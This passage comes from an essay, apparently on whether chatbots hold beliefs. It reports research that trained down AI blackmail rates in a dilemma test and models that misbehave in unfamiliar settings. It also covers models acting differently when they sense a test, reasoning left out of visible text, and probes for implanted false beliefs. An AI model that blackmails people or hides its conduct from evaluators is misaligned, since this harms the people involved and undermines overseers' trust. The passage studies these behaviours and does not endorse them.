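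When the examples also included good ethical reasons for the AI's decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best earlier result with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit. If the model held something like the view that blackmail is wrong, that would explain both its advice and its conduct.

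The reasons in the text therefore mattered more than its resemblance to the test. The advice was also of high quality because a Claude model had revised every reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that revision, the rate was 19%. It is also unclear what acquired the value. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

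Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that had worked best and who also describe a failure of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successors. Someone who had seen only the blackmail test would have concluded that the model had general scruples.

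### Why internal findings still need behaviour

Researchers who skip these tasks and try to read belief from a chatbot's internal states risk missing differences that its behaviour would reveal. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from documents or only from instructions. Yet the chatbots given only instructions often abandoned their claims under pressure.

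Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These picked out the subtle errors, which the chatbots mostly kept defending. The probes may have been detecting disbelief, or they may have been detecting the style of the training documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. We can't tell which from a probe's accuracy.

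Friedman and Duede make the general point that researchers have to know what a system does before they can say what a part of it is for. In their example from neuroscience, nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover that birds fly. They recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Asking the chatbot for the temperature of a cake is not a severe test of belief, because it can pass by repeating the documents, but asking for the gas mark is much closer to one.

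Friedman and Duede also want researchers to vary the setting. They describe work by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. A belief an interpreter finds in a fresh conversation may therefore be gone by the end of a long one. Friedman and Duede accept that such tests support conclusions only about the settings researchers have tried.

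Examining a model's internals still helps when its behaviour is misleading. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave differently in real use, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A probe that researchers have already checked against varied behaviour could reveal a difference that doesn't show in the model's text.

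### What a pass would leave open

A chatbot that passed the cake test would be robustly disposed to act as if cakes need 450°F. To pass, it would have combined the new claim with older training text about gas marks and scorched paper. A person who believed the claim would also combine it with what they already knew, so this gives an interpretationist no reason to deny that the chatbot believes it.

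Critics who want more than the right behaviour, such as Block and Davidson, could accept the result and still withhold the word "belief".
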